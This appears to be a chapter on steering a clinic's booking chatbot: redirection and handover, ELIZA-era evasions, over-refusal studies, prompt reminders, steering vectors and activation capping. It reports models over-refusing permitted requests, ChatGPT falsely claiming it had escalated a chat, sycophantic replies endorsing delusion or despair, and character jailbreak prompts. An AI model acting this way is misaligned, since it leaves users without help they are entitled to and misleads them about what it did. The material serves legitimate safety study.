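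The clinic therefore has to decide how to respond to each alarm and whether it has the staff to do so. If a nurse needs two minutes to review an alarm, 670 alarms take more than 22 hours a day, while the 220 that remain after the judge filters them take just over seven. A Stanford study of harmful chatbot conversations suggests having crisis responders review flagged chats, because many participants were in crisis repeatedly and giving them helpline numbers may not have been effective. But unless the clinic pays for someone to be on call overnight, a patient who writes at 2 a.m. will get only the assistant's reply until a nurse starts work at nine.

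## Redirecting the user and handing the conversation on

Once the clinic has decided to step in, it has seven moves to choose from, ranging from a short question to ending the chat.

### Seven moves, from lightest to heaviest

The example replies assume a clinic in the United States, where 988 reaches a crisis line and 911 reaches emergency services. A clinician should approve the wording of any similar replies before a real clinic uses them.

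A clarifying question is useful when a message could mean two things that call for different replies, such as "What about my tablets on Thursday?" The question should name both meanings so that the user can answer in a word or two. The system should not ask a patient with chest pain any questions, because that delays the ambulance.

- Good: "Do you want to know whether to bring your tablets, or whether to take them before the test?"
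- Bad: "Could you tell me a bit more about that?"

If a message contains both an allowed request and one the assistant should refer to someone else, the assistant can answer the allowed request and say who can answer the other. OpenAI similarly trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and respond cautiously where it safely can. This approach fails when the reply ignores the request that should be referred. For example, a patient might ask to move her test to Friday and whether to take her blood thinner that morning. If the reply doesn't mention the medicine, she may assume she should take it as usual.

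- Good: "Your test is now on Friday at 9:10. I can't advise you about the blood thinner, but the nurse can. She's on 555-0140 from 9 a.m. on Thursday."
- Bad: "All done! You're booked for Friday at 9:10."

When a patient goes off topic but doesn't need anything new, the assistant can acknowledge what she said and link it back to the task. This is a poor choice when her remark matters more than the task. Redirecting her may also help the model return to its usual character, since practical questions had that effect on one role-playing model. Developers can train a model to redirect users this way, as a later section explains.

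- Good, after "I hate needles": "A lot of people do. Shall I add a note so the nurse knows before you come in?"
- Bad, after "I don't see the point of going on": "I'm sorry to hear that! Would you like to keep Thursday's appointment?"

Some requests, like converting a recipe, don't need a referral but are entirely outside what the assistant can answer. The assistant should then say plainly what it can't do. If the reply implies that the user's wording was the problem, they will rephrase the question and still get no answer. A false assurance is worse, such as ChatGPT's claim to Allan Brooks that it had escalated his conversation for human review.

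- Good: "I can't help with recipes. I can book, move or cancel appointments and tell you how to prepare for them."
- Bad: "I'm not sure I understood that. Could you put it another way?"

Referring the patient to a person or service is appropriate when she needs help that someone else can give. The referral fails if the service is closed when she reads the reply, or if she has already tried it and the assistant has nothing else to offer.

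- Good, at 2 a.m.: "I'm an automated booking assistant, and this deserves a person. You can call or text 988 now, at any hour. If you might hurt yourself, please call 911. If you've tried 988 and it didn't help, tell me and I'll give you another number."
- Bad, at 2 a.m.: "Please speak to a mental health professional. Our phone lines open at 9 a.m."

The software can also pass the turn to another model. This suits a patient who switches to Turkish, provided the clinic has a second model that did better in the clinic's Turkish tests. The second model needs the earlier messages, or the patient will have to repeat herself. Passing the blood thinner question to another model would not replace a referral to a nurse.

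- Good, in Turkish: "A different assistant is answering now because it works better in Turkish. It has your earlier messages, and your test is still on Friday at 9:10."
- Bad: "Hello! How can I help you today?"

Ending or restarting the chat is the most disruptive option because it discards what the patient has written. It makes sense when the chat history itself is the problem, for example after the assistant has given contradictory times and both remain in the model's input. The clinic should never use it on a patient in distress.

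- Good: "I've given you two different times, and I'm sorry. Your test is on Friday at 9:10. If you start a new chat, I'll work from that booking."
- Bad, at 2 a.m.: "This conversation has reached its limit. Goodbye."

### How early chatbots hid their ignorance

The question "Could you tell me a bit more about that?" could have come from ELIZA, the chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) describes how the program finds the most important keyword in a sentence and rearranges the sentence using a rule attached to that word. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that setting because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

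The script that Weizenbaum published with the paper shows how ELIZA kept a conversation going. The script's rules could turn "I can't sleep" into "How do you know you can't sleep". When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a stock remark such as "Please go on", or returned to a stored phrase with "Earlier you said your…". ELIZA had no task and hadn't understood the stored phrase, so returning to it only looked like linking back to the task.

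Weizenbaum saw that a program that conceals its misunderstandings gives people no reason to correct them, so he proposed that a successor reveal the limits of its knowledge. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) cautions against relying on his later account of why he chose psychiatry, since the title of his 1966 paper describes ELIZA as a tool for studying communication between people and machines.

PARRY, by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, simulated a paranoid patient. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) reproduces a transcript in which the interviewer says "Tell me more", and PARRY asks whether the interviewer knows anything about bookies, then complains about a bookie who hadn't paid. Psychiatrists could not distinguish PARRY from real patients better than chance. Hutchens reports the explanation that paranoid patients also tend to be unresponsive and change the subject.

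Programs in the Loebner Prize, a contest that began in 1991, had to convince judges that they were human. Thomas Whalen gave his entry the character of a cleaner who barely read and missed evening television because he worked nights, which limited what a judge could expect him to know. The program mentioned the cleaner's trouble at work as soon as it could, to encourage the judge to ask about it. It could explain that the cleaner's boss suspected him of stealing a radio, but it often answered questions outside the story with "Huh?" or "I don't know."

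Hutchens built his own entry, HeX, in a month. After answering, it sometimes introduced a new subject, always one for which he had stored replies. If it found no reply, it could accuse the judge of bad grammar.

These programs and the clinic's assistant use some of the same techniques, and both do better on subjects they were prepared for. They differ in whether the user can tell that her question is still unanswered. A patient who reads "I can't advise you about the blood thinner" knows to ask someone else, but she couldn't tell that from "Please go on."

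Admitting ignorance may be less popular with users, though. According to Hutchens, Whalen found that judges disliked "I don't know" and tolerated an irrelevant remark better. They also preferred their own subjects to those a program introduced. But the judges were trying to unmask a machine, and none of them needed practical help, such as a nurse's phone number.

### When the user explains what she meant

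An assistant can be wrong to refuse a request. Suppose a patient with an evening appointment asks, "How do I get into the building after the doors lock?" An assistant that mistakes her for a burglar will refuse, and she will have to explain why she is asking. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models become more helpful after such an explanation.

The team took 398 requests that looked harmful and gave each an innocent purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and later says it is for a marketing course. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the user's later messages, following a planned sequence of moves. The user might explain the purpose, ask again in light of it, object to the refusal, reword the request or just write "I see, okay." They ran 5,970 conversations across 14 models, with an average of four replies each.

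For each request, Zheng and colleagues prepared a checklist of harmless information the user would want, with 18 items on average. They measured usefulness as the percentage of those items the model supplied. Another model rated every reply for harm from 1 to 5, and they counted a conversation as harmful if any reply scored 4 or more.

| Model | Useful: first reply (%) | Useful: purpose given at the start (%) | Useful: no later explanation (%) | Useful: purpose explained later (%) | Harmful: first reply → purpose explained later (%) |
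|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 42.8 | 65.4 | 4.3 → 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 52.1 | 31.4 | 57.4 | 18.1 → 51.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 28.5 | 49.9 | 7.9 → 12.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 15.3 | 52.5 | 5.6 → 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 44.1 | 66.3 | 24.9 → 65.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 49.6 | 75.2 | 9.4 → 65.0 |

All 14 models supplied far more information when the user gave the purpose at the start, so they already had it and withheld it because they misread the request. Thirteen supplied even more when the explanation came later. That comparison favors the longer conversations, because several replies can cover more of a checklist than one. Conversations without an explanation are a fairer comparison, and in those, usefulness rose by only 4.6 to 19.9 percentage points after the first reply. After allowing for the first reply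 and the conversation's length, Zheng and colleagues found that each extra clarification added about 10 points.

When users objected or reworded their request, replies were 7.1 points less useful than the same model's average, while replies to an explanation of purpose were 16.4 points more useful. Remarks like "I see, okay" got the least useful replies, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as models becoming more cautious when users disengage. A simpler explanation is that users who make such remarks aren't asking for anything.

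With explanations, the share of harmful conversations rose by 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some increase is expected because each extra reply is another chance to score 4, but that can't explain such a large difference between models. Conversations that began with a flat refusal also ended up about as harmful, on average, as those that began with some help, so an operator can't assume that a model that refuses firmly at first will stay safe.

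Every user in this benchmark was honest by design. A malicious user could tell the same story about a marketing course, and the results don't show how often that would work. Language models wrote the users' messages and judged the replies, although three human annotators found 82.1% of sampled messages natural by majority vote.

The clinic's assistant should itself ask for an explanation when the patient's purpose would change the answer. A patient who gets a flat refusal may object or give up, and neither would have helped in the experiment. The assistant could ask "Do you have an evening appointment?" to learn what it needs to know. But if the patient asks when her neighbour's appointment is, no explanation should change the answer.

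### Ending every conversation early

In February 2023, Microsoft applied the most drastic measure, ending the conversation, to all users of its Bing chatbot. A week into the public preview, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* acknowledged that the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into an unsuitable tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft then capped sessions at five turns, each a question and a reply, and users at 50 turns a day. At the limit, Bing replied, "I've reached my limit, will you hit 'New topic,' please?", according to *Microsoft’s Bing AI Chatbot Is Now Limited To 50 Turns Per Day*. Starting a new topic cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input.

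A turn limit needs no detector and catches every long conversation, but it also interrupts users who are still on familiar ground when they reach it. Microsoft defended its five-turn limit by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 50 messages is 25 turns, so the second figure doesn't show how many people a five-turn limit would cut off.

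Five days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* reported that many users had asked for longer chats. The company also explained that it had acted in response to a handful of cases of a kind that internal testing would not typically find. It raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*, and to 20 and 200 by the end of March, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).

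The cap was a reasonable temporary measure because Microsoft could apply it immediately while it worked out what was going wrong. It would suit the clinic less well, because a patient might spend four turns choosing a date before she mentions that she can't sleep, and a restart would then erase the remark.

### Passing messages to another model

OpenAI took a lighter approach with ChatGPT. The September 2025 system behind the complaints in the previous section switches models one message at a time. In the statement Willison reproduced, Nick Turley compared this to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to a reasoning model. The switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked, but The Decoder noted that the change was otherwise easy to miss. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* added that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to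 be to trigger the switch.

Switching models for one message at a time limits the damage from a false alarm, because the usual model returns with the next ordinary message. But someone who has just disclosed something painful may change the subject out of embarrassment. If a patient writes that she sees no point in going on and then adds "Anyway, is Friday still OK?", the usual model could answer the second message when she most needs a careful reply.

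OpenAI also changed which model received these messages. At first, its router sent signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which may reply more carefully but take longer, so a user could leave before the answer arrived. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) announced that these messages would go to GPT-5 Instant when a user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting, so that help arrived faster.

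The general router chose between fast and reasoning models for all kinds of questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI had withdrawn it after about four months from users on the free and cheapest plans but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The router was also expensive. Sam Altman had said that it raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%.

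The withdrawal also stopped the forwarding of distressed messages for those users. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant, its new default model, scored better on safety benchmarks. That may be true, but the episode shows the risk of attaching a safety feature to a system that also manages speed and cost, since the router became unpopular for other reasons and OpenAI removed the safety feature along with it.

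By May 2026, OpenAI was describing an arrangement that relied more on the model the user was already talking to. It had trained ChatGPT to de-escalate, refuse dangerous details and guide people towards support, using the safety summaries described earlier. The default model was by then GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI doesn't mention switching models in its description, so it is unclear whether paying subscribers' messages still go through the router.

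Training the main model avoids a sudden change of voice and the risk of a failed handover. But the clinic can't retrain a model it rents, so passing some messages to another model may still be its best option.

### Handing over to staff

When the assistant transfers a patient to a nurse, the patient needs to know who will contact her and when, and the nurse needs enough of the conversation that the patient doesn't have to start again. A short note could read: "Asked at 7:40 p.m. whether to skip her blood thinner before Friday's test. The assistant gave no advice. Wants a call before noon on Thursday." If the patient is in distress, the note should quote her exact words, because a summary such as "upset about appointment" could hide the reason for the transfer.

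The software should check that the nurse's system has received the note before the assistant promises anything. If nobody is on duty, the assistant has to say so. At 2 a.m., "A nurse will read this at nine, and 988 is open now" is more useful than "Someone will be with you shortly."

In some places the law requires a referral. New York (since November 2025) and California (since January 2026) require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. Both laws exempt bots that businesses use only for customer service, so an appointment assistant may fall outside them. The December 2025 draft of China's 2026 rules on human-like chat services required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide, and required the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact.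 The final rules may differ, so operators in China should check them. Even where no such law applies, the clinic has the same practical reason to refer a patient in crisis.

### When redirection feels like abandonment

People sometimes tell a chatbot things they haven't told anyone else. If it answers with a helpline number, they may feel rejected for being honest. The OpenAI forum user who had already tried the helplines and found them cold described a similar feeling.

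There is other evidence that people dislike being redirected. ChatGPT users objected to being switched between models, and Bing users asked for their long chats back. OpenAI told WIRED that users without a Plus or Pro subscription preferred the standard chat to the router, though waiting times may have mattered more to them than the handling of distress.

These reactions show what people wanted at the time, which isn't always what helped them. Allan Brooks kept talking to ChatGPT for about three weeks. A firm redirection in the first few days might have spared him much of that, though he might well have complained about being redirected. Complaints and usage figures can't show whether people who received a referral reached anyone, or whether they did better than they would have if the chatbot had continued the conversation.

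The objection is strongest against replies that give a phone number and end the discussion. A referral doesn't have to end the conversation. The assistant can stay available while the patient decides whether to call, help her find another service if the first didn't work, and still move her appointment if she asks. But a patient who finds the assistant easier to talk to than a stranger on the phone may never make the call. So the assistant should keep reminding her how to reach a person, but it shouldn't refuse to answer other questions until she calls.

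The clinic can learn how its own referrals turn out. When the nurse starts at nine, she can phone each patient the assistant referred overnight, ask whether they reached anyone, and offer help to those who didn't.

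## Holding the model in place with prompts and activation steering

The patient can see a redirection or a handover. The clinic's software can also act on the model during the conversation, without retraining it. It can add text to the model's input that the patient never sees, which works with any chatbot, or change the model's activations, if the clinic has access to them.

### How system prompts lose their hold

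Reminders are useful because models can gradually stop following the system prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this by having two copies of a model talk to each other under different system prompts. One copy might be told to "Always reply in French". In each of eight rounds, the team replaced the other copy's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less as the rounds went on and began to follow the other copy's.

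That model dates from 2023, and newer ones may follow their system prompts for longer. To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly constant during each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Attention to the prompt and adherence to it declined together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

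The simplest remedy is to insert the system prompt again before the user's messages. The team compared this with split-softmax, its own method for directly raising the prompt's share of attention. Split-softmax changes a share of π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total remains 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2.

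In 16-turn conversations, repeating the prompt worked better in the later turns and split-softmax in the earlier ones. The more strongly the team applied either method, the worse the model did on general exam questions. Repetition also lengthens the input, by 4,000 words if the clinic repeats a 200-word prompt before each of 20 messages.

### When to remind the model

The clinic could save space by repeating the prompt only occasionally. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tried reminders at the fourth and seventh turns of simulated customer service conversations. The tested models played customers with goals such as changing a flight, and each reminder restated the customer's goal. At each turn, the team measured how far the tested model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, given the same goal and conversation.

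Without reminders, the divergence levelled off instead of growing without limit. To estimate the level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change = *a* + *b* × current divergence

If *a* is 4 and *b* is −0.2, a divergence of 10 tends to rise by 2 and a divergence of 30 tends to fall by 2. The change is zero at −*a*/*b*, or 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. With reminders, another model also rated the customers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale for how well they kept to their goals.

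A negative *b* is weak evidence that something pulls the model back, because random variation around a fixed level would also make *b* negative. Divergence can also be steady but high, since a model that ignored its instructions equally at every turn would show no growing drift. The more useful finding for the clinic is that divergence usually dropped right after a reminder but in some cases rose again later, so the effect of one reminder may not last. How well this carries over to models playing the assistant still needs to be tested.

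*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports drift in 455 of 4,338 assistant turns in sessions for older adults. In five of the six types of session, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle. In sessions on physical wellness, it rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth of the session to 38% in the seventh.

The clinic can't time a reminder for 60% of the way through a conversation, because it doesn't know when a patient will stop writing. It could send one after a set number of turns or when a detector fires. To choose the number of turns, it could copy test conversations at several points and ask a fixed question in each copy, as Li's team did. *ContextEcho* (2026) applies a similar method to 23 models in long coding sessions. It asks each model to set the task aside for one brief question, then scores the answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like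 it is.

### Pointing back to the prompt or the question

A reminder can also go at the end of the input, after the user's message. Lei and colleagues tried two suffixes of this kind on OffTopicEval, their test of whether assistants keep to their scope. P-ground tells the model to "forget about the above text and focus on system prompt". Q-ground tells it to rewrite the user's message as the closest minimal question. Both then require the model to begin its reply with a yes or no to show whether it will answer, so part of any improvement may come from making that decision first.

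| Model | In-scope accepted (%): no suffix / Q-ground / P-ground | Reworded out-of-scope refused (%): no suffix / Q-ground / P-ground |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.62 / 91.43 / 98.29 | 4.21 / 37.09 / 85.43 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.57 / 88.57 / 86.19 | 23.95 / 73.26 / 96.80 |
| Phi-4 | 95.14 / 90.76 / 84.38 | 27.75 / 75.10 / 80.03 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 / 76.26 / 79.65 | 76.44 / 89.36 / 99.27 |
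| Gemma 3 27B | 73.71 / 92.66 / 37.14 | 18.21 / 19.46 / 69.30 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 / 98.40 / 98.19 | 63.35 / 74.52 / 73.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67 / 81.93 / 56.57 | 37.32 / 70.56 / 93.81 |

P-ground, a suffix of a few sentences, raised Llama's overall score from 53.92 to 94.99, close to the scores of the best closed models. It also made Gemma refuse nearly two-thirds of in-scope questions. Q-ground led Gemma to accept more in-scope questions, but Gemma's refusal rate for plainly off-topic ones fell from 94.22% to 63.79%.

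The two closed models had less room to improve. GPT-5's score rose from 89.04 to 92.17 with Q-ground and to 91.89 with P-ground. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score rose from 79.90 to 83.57 with Q-ground but fell to 71.44 with P-ground, because the model rejected many in-scope questions.

Language matters as much as the choice of model. In English, P-ground slightly raised the share of in-scope questions that Mistral accepted. In Hindi, it cut that share from 66.57% to 18.57%, and in Chinese from 75.43% to 30.48%. A clinic that tested the suffix only in English could launch an assistant that rejects about four out of five in-scope requests in Hindi.

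These tests used single questions, and each suffix carries a further risk in a conversation. "The above text" includes everything the patient has written, so a model that followed P-ground literally might lose track of which appointment she wants to move, or of her remark that she can't sleep. Q-ground could remove the most important part of a message, for example by reducing "Cancel Thursday, and everything after it. I won't be needing them" to a request to cancel all her appointments. The clinic should therefore run its distress detector on the original message and use the suffix only for judging scope.

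### Summarising and starting afresh

If the earlier conversation is causing the problem, the software can replace it with a summary. The model then receives the system prompt, the summary and the patient's latest message, and the patient sees no break in the chat.

Resetting the conversation with a summary looks most promising after the assistant has made a mistake. Llama 3.3 70B refused far fewer off-topic questions once it had answered one, and a summary could leave that answer out. A summary can also gather scattered details into one message, as Laban and colleagues' bulleted list did with little loss of performance. But their list was complete and correct, while a summary written by a language model may omit details or get them wrong.

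The clinic can reduce that risk by deciding what every summary must contain. Confirmed bookings should come from the booking system, not from the model's account of them. Anything the patient has said about her state of mind should appear in her own words. Repeating the warm, intimate tone of the assistant's replies from a drifted conversation could restart the drift. But leaving the replies out isn't safe either, because the patient may refer to "the second one" on a list the assistant gave her.

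### Steering vectors

The software can add numbers to the model's activations instead of adding text to its prompt. These numbers form a steering vector, which represents the difference between two kinds of behaviour. Suppose the activations average (3, 5) when the model declines an off-topic question and (2, 1) when it answers one. The difference is (1, 4), and adding it while the model writes makes refusal more likely. Multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number strengthens or weakens the effect.

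*EnSToM* (Suh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) built such a vector for banking assistants from 100 off-topic questions. It paired each question with two answers, one that refused and returned to the topic and one that went along with the question, then averaged the differences in activations between the two. Adding the vector at a fixed strength made Llama 2 7B refuse far more off-topic messages, but also many ordinary ones.

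Their solution was to vary the strength with entropy, measured this time over the model's next-token probabilities instead of over the meanings of repeated answers. They calculated it from the activations partway through the network, at layer 16, where off-topic messages tended to produce lower entropy than on-topic ones. If *H* is the entropy, the strength at that layer is

strength = 1.5 / (1 + e^(5 × (*H* − 7.5)))

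An entropy of 7 gives a strength of about 1.39, close to the maximum of 1.5, and an entropy of 8 gives about 0.11. The software therefore steers strongly towards refusal when a message looks off-topic and barely at all when it doesn't.

| Method (Llama 2 7B) | Off-topic messages refused | On-topic messages answered |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 28.2% | 93.8% |
| Vector at fixed strength | 80% | 70% |
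| Vector scaled by entropy | 70.9% | 89.5% |

Scaling recovered most of the lost answers while keeping most of the extra refusals. On a newer model, Ministral 8B, the scaled vector raised the refusal rate for off-topic messages from 25% to 63%, while the answer rate for on-topic messages fell from 98% to 91%.

The entropy signal is noisy. About 40% of on-topic messages received a steering strength of 1.0 or more. In one conversation about insurance sold through a bank, the user asked which documents a life insurance application needed, and the model replied that it couldn't access personal banking information. Suh and colleagues also chose the layer and the threshold by hand, and a poor choice removes most of the benefit. With a threshold of 4 or below, the model refused only about 30% of off-topic messages. Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent, and at a strength of 3 the model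 repeated the word "initials" over and over.

A language model wrote all the test conversations, and off-topic messages written by people have proved harder to catch. Vectors built from conversations about education, health and insurance worked nearly as well on the banking test as the banking vector did. That makes the method easy to reuse, but it also suggests that the banking vector mostly encodes a general tendency to refuse and little about banking.

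### Why OffTopicEval found smaller gains

Lei and colleagues also tried steering vectors and concluded that the vectors helped little. They tested three models, with 4 to 15 billion parameters, as a banking assistant and an appointment assistant. Scores rose by 9.84 to 17.09 points for Qwen-3 4B and Ministral 8B, but by only 2.60 and 3.81 points for Phi-4. P-ground had raised Phi-4's average score over all 21 assistants by 14.88 points.

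The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Phi-4 already scored 86.98 as the banking assistant, which left little room to improve. The comparison with P-ground's 41-point gain is also unfair, because that gain came from Llama 3.3 70B, which the team did not try to steer with vectors.

How the team built the vectors may matter more. For each assistant, they wrote a second, reversed system prompt that told it to reject in-scope questions and accept all others. They ran 15 in-scope questions under both prompts and summed the differences in activations. Because the assistant should answer these questions under the real prompt and refuse them under the reversed one, the vector mixes "keep to the policy" with "answer the question". The second part is the opposite of what the assistant should do with an off-topic message. The results fit this explanation, since Phi-4 and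 Qwen did best with the vector added and Ministral did best with it subtracted.

They also used the same steering strength for every message, while Suh's team reduced it for messages that looked on-topic. As the appointment assistant, Ministral got better at refusing, but the share of in-scope questions it accepted fell from 77.14% to 64.71%.

Even the modest gains are uncertain. The team tried half of each model's layers and 13 steering strengths, including zero, and reported the best combination. Judging from the published percentages, they tested each assistant on only about 35 in-scope questions and 64 of each out-of-scope kind. Phi-4's improvement on direct questions is one extra refusal per assistant.

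### Activation capping

A steering vector pushes the model even when nothing is wrong, unless the software varies its strength. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues developed, leaves activations alone until they move too far from the default assistant. It uses the Assistant Axis, the direction that measures how close a model is to that character:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, and the projection ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along the axis. The threshold τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 5.

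- Activations of (5, 5) have a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Since 7 − 5 is positive, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.
- Activations of (2, 1) have a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The minimum is 2 − 5 = −3, so the software adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8). The result is (3.8, 3.4), which has a projection of exactly 5.

The correction changes only the activations' position along the axis, so most information about the subject of the conversation stays the same at that layer.

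To choose τ, the team measured where the replies used to build the axis fall along it, then tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those positions as thresholds. The 25th percentile best balanced preventing harm with keeping the model's abilities. It is close to the default assistant's average position, so capping probably adjusts many ordinary replies slightly as well as the ones that have drifted. Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the later part of the network.

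Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed with it. The team chose the capping settings based on results from these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

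The prompts were deliberate attacks, but a patient who drifts isn't attacking the model. The evidence on capping for unintentional drift comes from a few conversations in which the team kept the user's messages and regenerated the replies with capping.

In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening a conscious AI, and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Qwen originally promised to be an isolated user's companion forever, while the capped version offered support but suggested contact with other people. Llama had originally endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised signs of serious distress in that user.

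The new replies are clearly better, although the team doesn't claim they were the best possible. The user's messages were fixed, so the replays can't show how a person would have reacted to the more cautious replies. Someone who had come to rely on the model's affection might have pressed harder or left.

The cap needs a threshold that suits the language. With the English threshold, the software could constantly steer a Turkish conversation that had not drifted.

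### Is the default worth returning to?

All of these methods return the model to its instructions or its usual character, so they help only as far as those are good. The clearest problem is the patient's blood thinner question, which probably leaves the model close to its default character, so capping would change little even if the model's usual advice is wrong. Capping preserved the models' scores on general knowledge but didn't give them knowledge they lacked.

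Reminders have the same weakness. If the clinic repeats its original four-sentence scope statement at every turn, the assistant will be more likely to offer a patient with chest pain the next free slot, and to tell the patient who writes at 2 a.m. that it can only help with appointments. An operator should fix the instructions before making the model follow them more closely.

The default character may not be well defined either. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that post-training leaves the assistant as an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training text. If that is right, the model may have no settled way of talking to someone in despair. Lu's team partly agrees, warning that the default can lack the nuance difficult situations require, and recommends work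 on building the character as well as holding the model to it. Still, even an imperfect default can be much safer than the alternative. In the replayed conversations, the model's usual caution was plainly better than the behavior that had replaced it.

Capping might also suppress role-play or warmth that users want. Asking for a particular voice in creative writing is one of the things that moves a model away from its default, so capping would take effect when a parent asks for a dragon's account of its first blood test. That needn't prevent the story, since Qwen still played the information broker when the team capped it in the insider trading conversation, but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. The experiment didn't test whether capping makes a model's characters duller, and one conversation isn't enough to tell.

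The evidence on warmth is also thin. The team suspected that capping might weaken emotional intelligence, so it included a test for this and found no sign of damage. But the test has only 171 problems and doesn't measure whether a frightened patient would find the replies kind. Capping could do more harm to a companion app, or to a language tutor that plays a waiter, than to an appointment desk.

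The clinic could try setting the threshold τ from its own assistant's replies instead of the model's general default. It would collect test conversations that a nurse had approved, including gentle replies to anxious patients, and set τ low enough to leave nearly all of them unchanged. That should preserve the warmth the clinic wants, but a lower threshold would also let the model drift further before the software corrected it.

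## Steering by an objective

In the methods described so far, a person decides when and how to steer, by setting a threshold, choosing a referral or writing a reminder. An operator can instead define a score for good conversations, called the objective, and let software look for the replies that maximise it over a conversation. The assistant then redirects the patient whenever that scores better than the alternatives, without an explicit rule for when to do so.

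### States, actions, rewards and policies

Researchers often describe such a system as a Markov decision process. For the clinic's assistant, its main parts are:

- The state is what the software knows when it has to reply, including the conversation so far, the time, the patient's bookings and whether a nurse is on duty.
- An action is a possible reply, or a type of reply such as a clarifying question or a referral.
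- The reward is a number the software gives each reply.
- The policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything relevant from earlier turns. If the state leaves out the patient's remark that she can't sleep, the policy can't use it.

If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards for successive replies, the objective is the average, over many conversations, of

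*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a clarifying question that has a reward of 0.2 and leads to a reply with a reward of 2 has a total of 0.2 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.0. This is higher than the total for a guess that has a reward of 1.5 and ends the conversation.

A simple reward for the clinic could add three terms, each between 0 and 1:

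reward = *a* × help given + *b* × staying on familiar ground + *c* × smoothness of the transition

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* express the clinic's priorities. The table scores three replies to the question about skipping a blood thinner, using invented numbers.

| Reply | Help | Familiar ground | Smoothness | Reward with weights 1, 1, 0.5 | Reward with weights 2, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
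| "Yes, skip it that morning." | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| "I can only help with appointments." | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| "The nurse can tell you. She's on 555-0140 from 9 a.m. Do you need directions for Friday?" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The referral scores higher with the first set of weights, but the medical advice scores higher with the second, because enough apparent help makes up for leaving familiar ground. Someone who couldn't tell whether the advice was right might also give it 0.9 for help, a problem the next section discusses.

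The smoothness term can do harm too. If a patient writes that she sees no point in going on, a reply that smoothly returns to Thursday's appointment would score well. The clinic should set the term's weight to zero when there are signs of distress.

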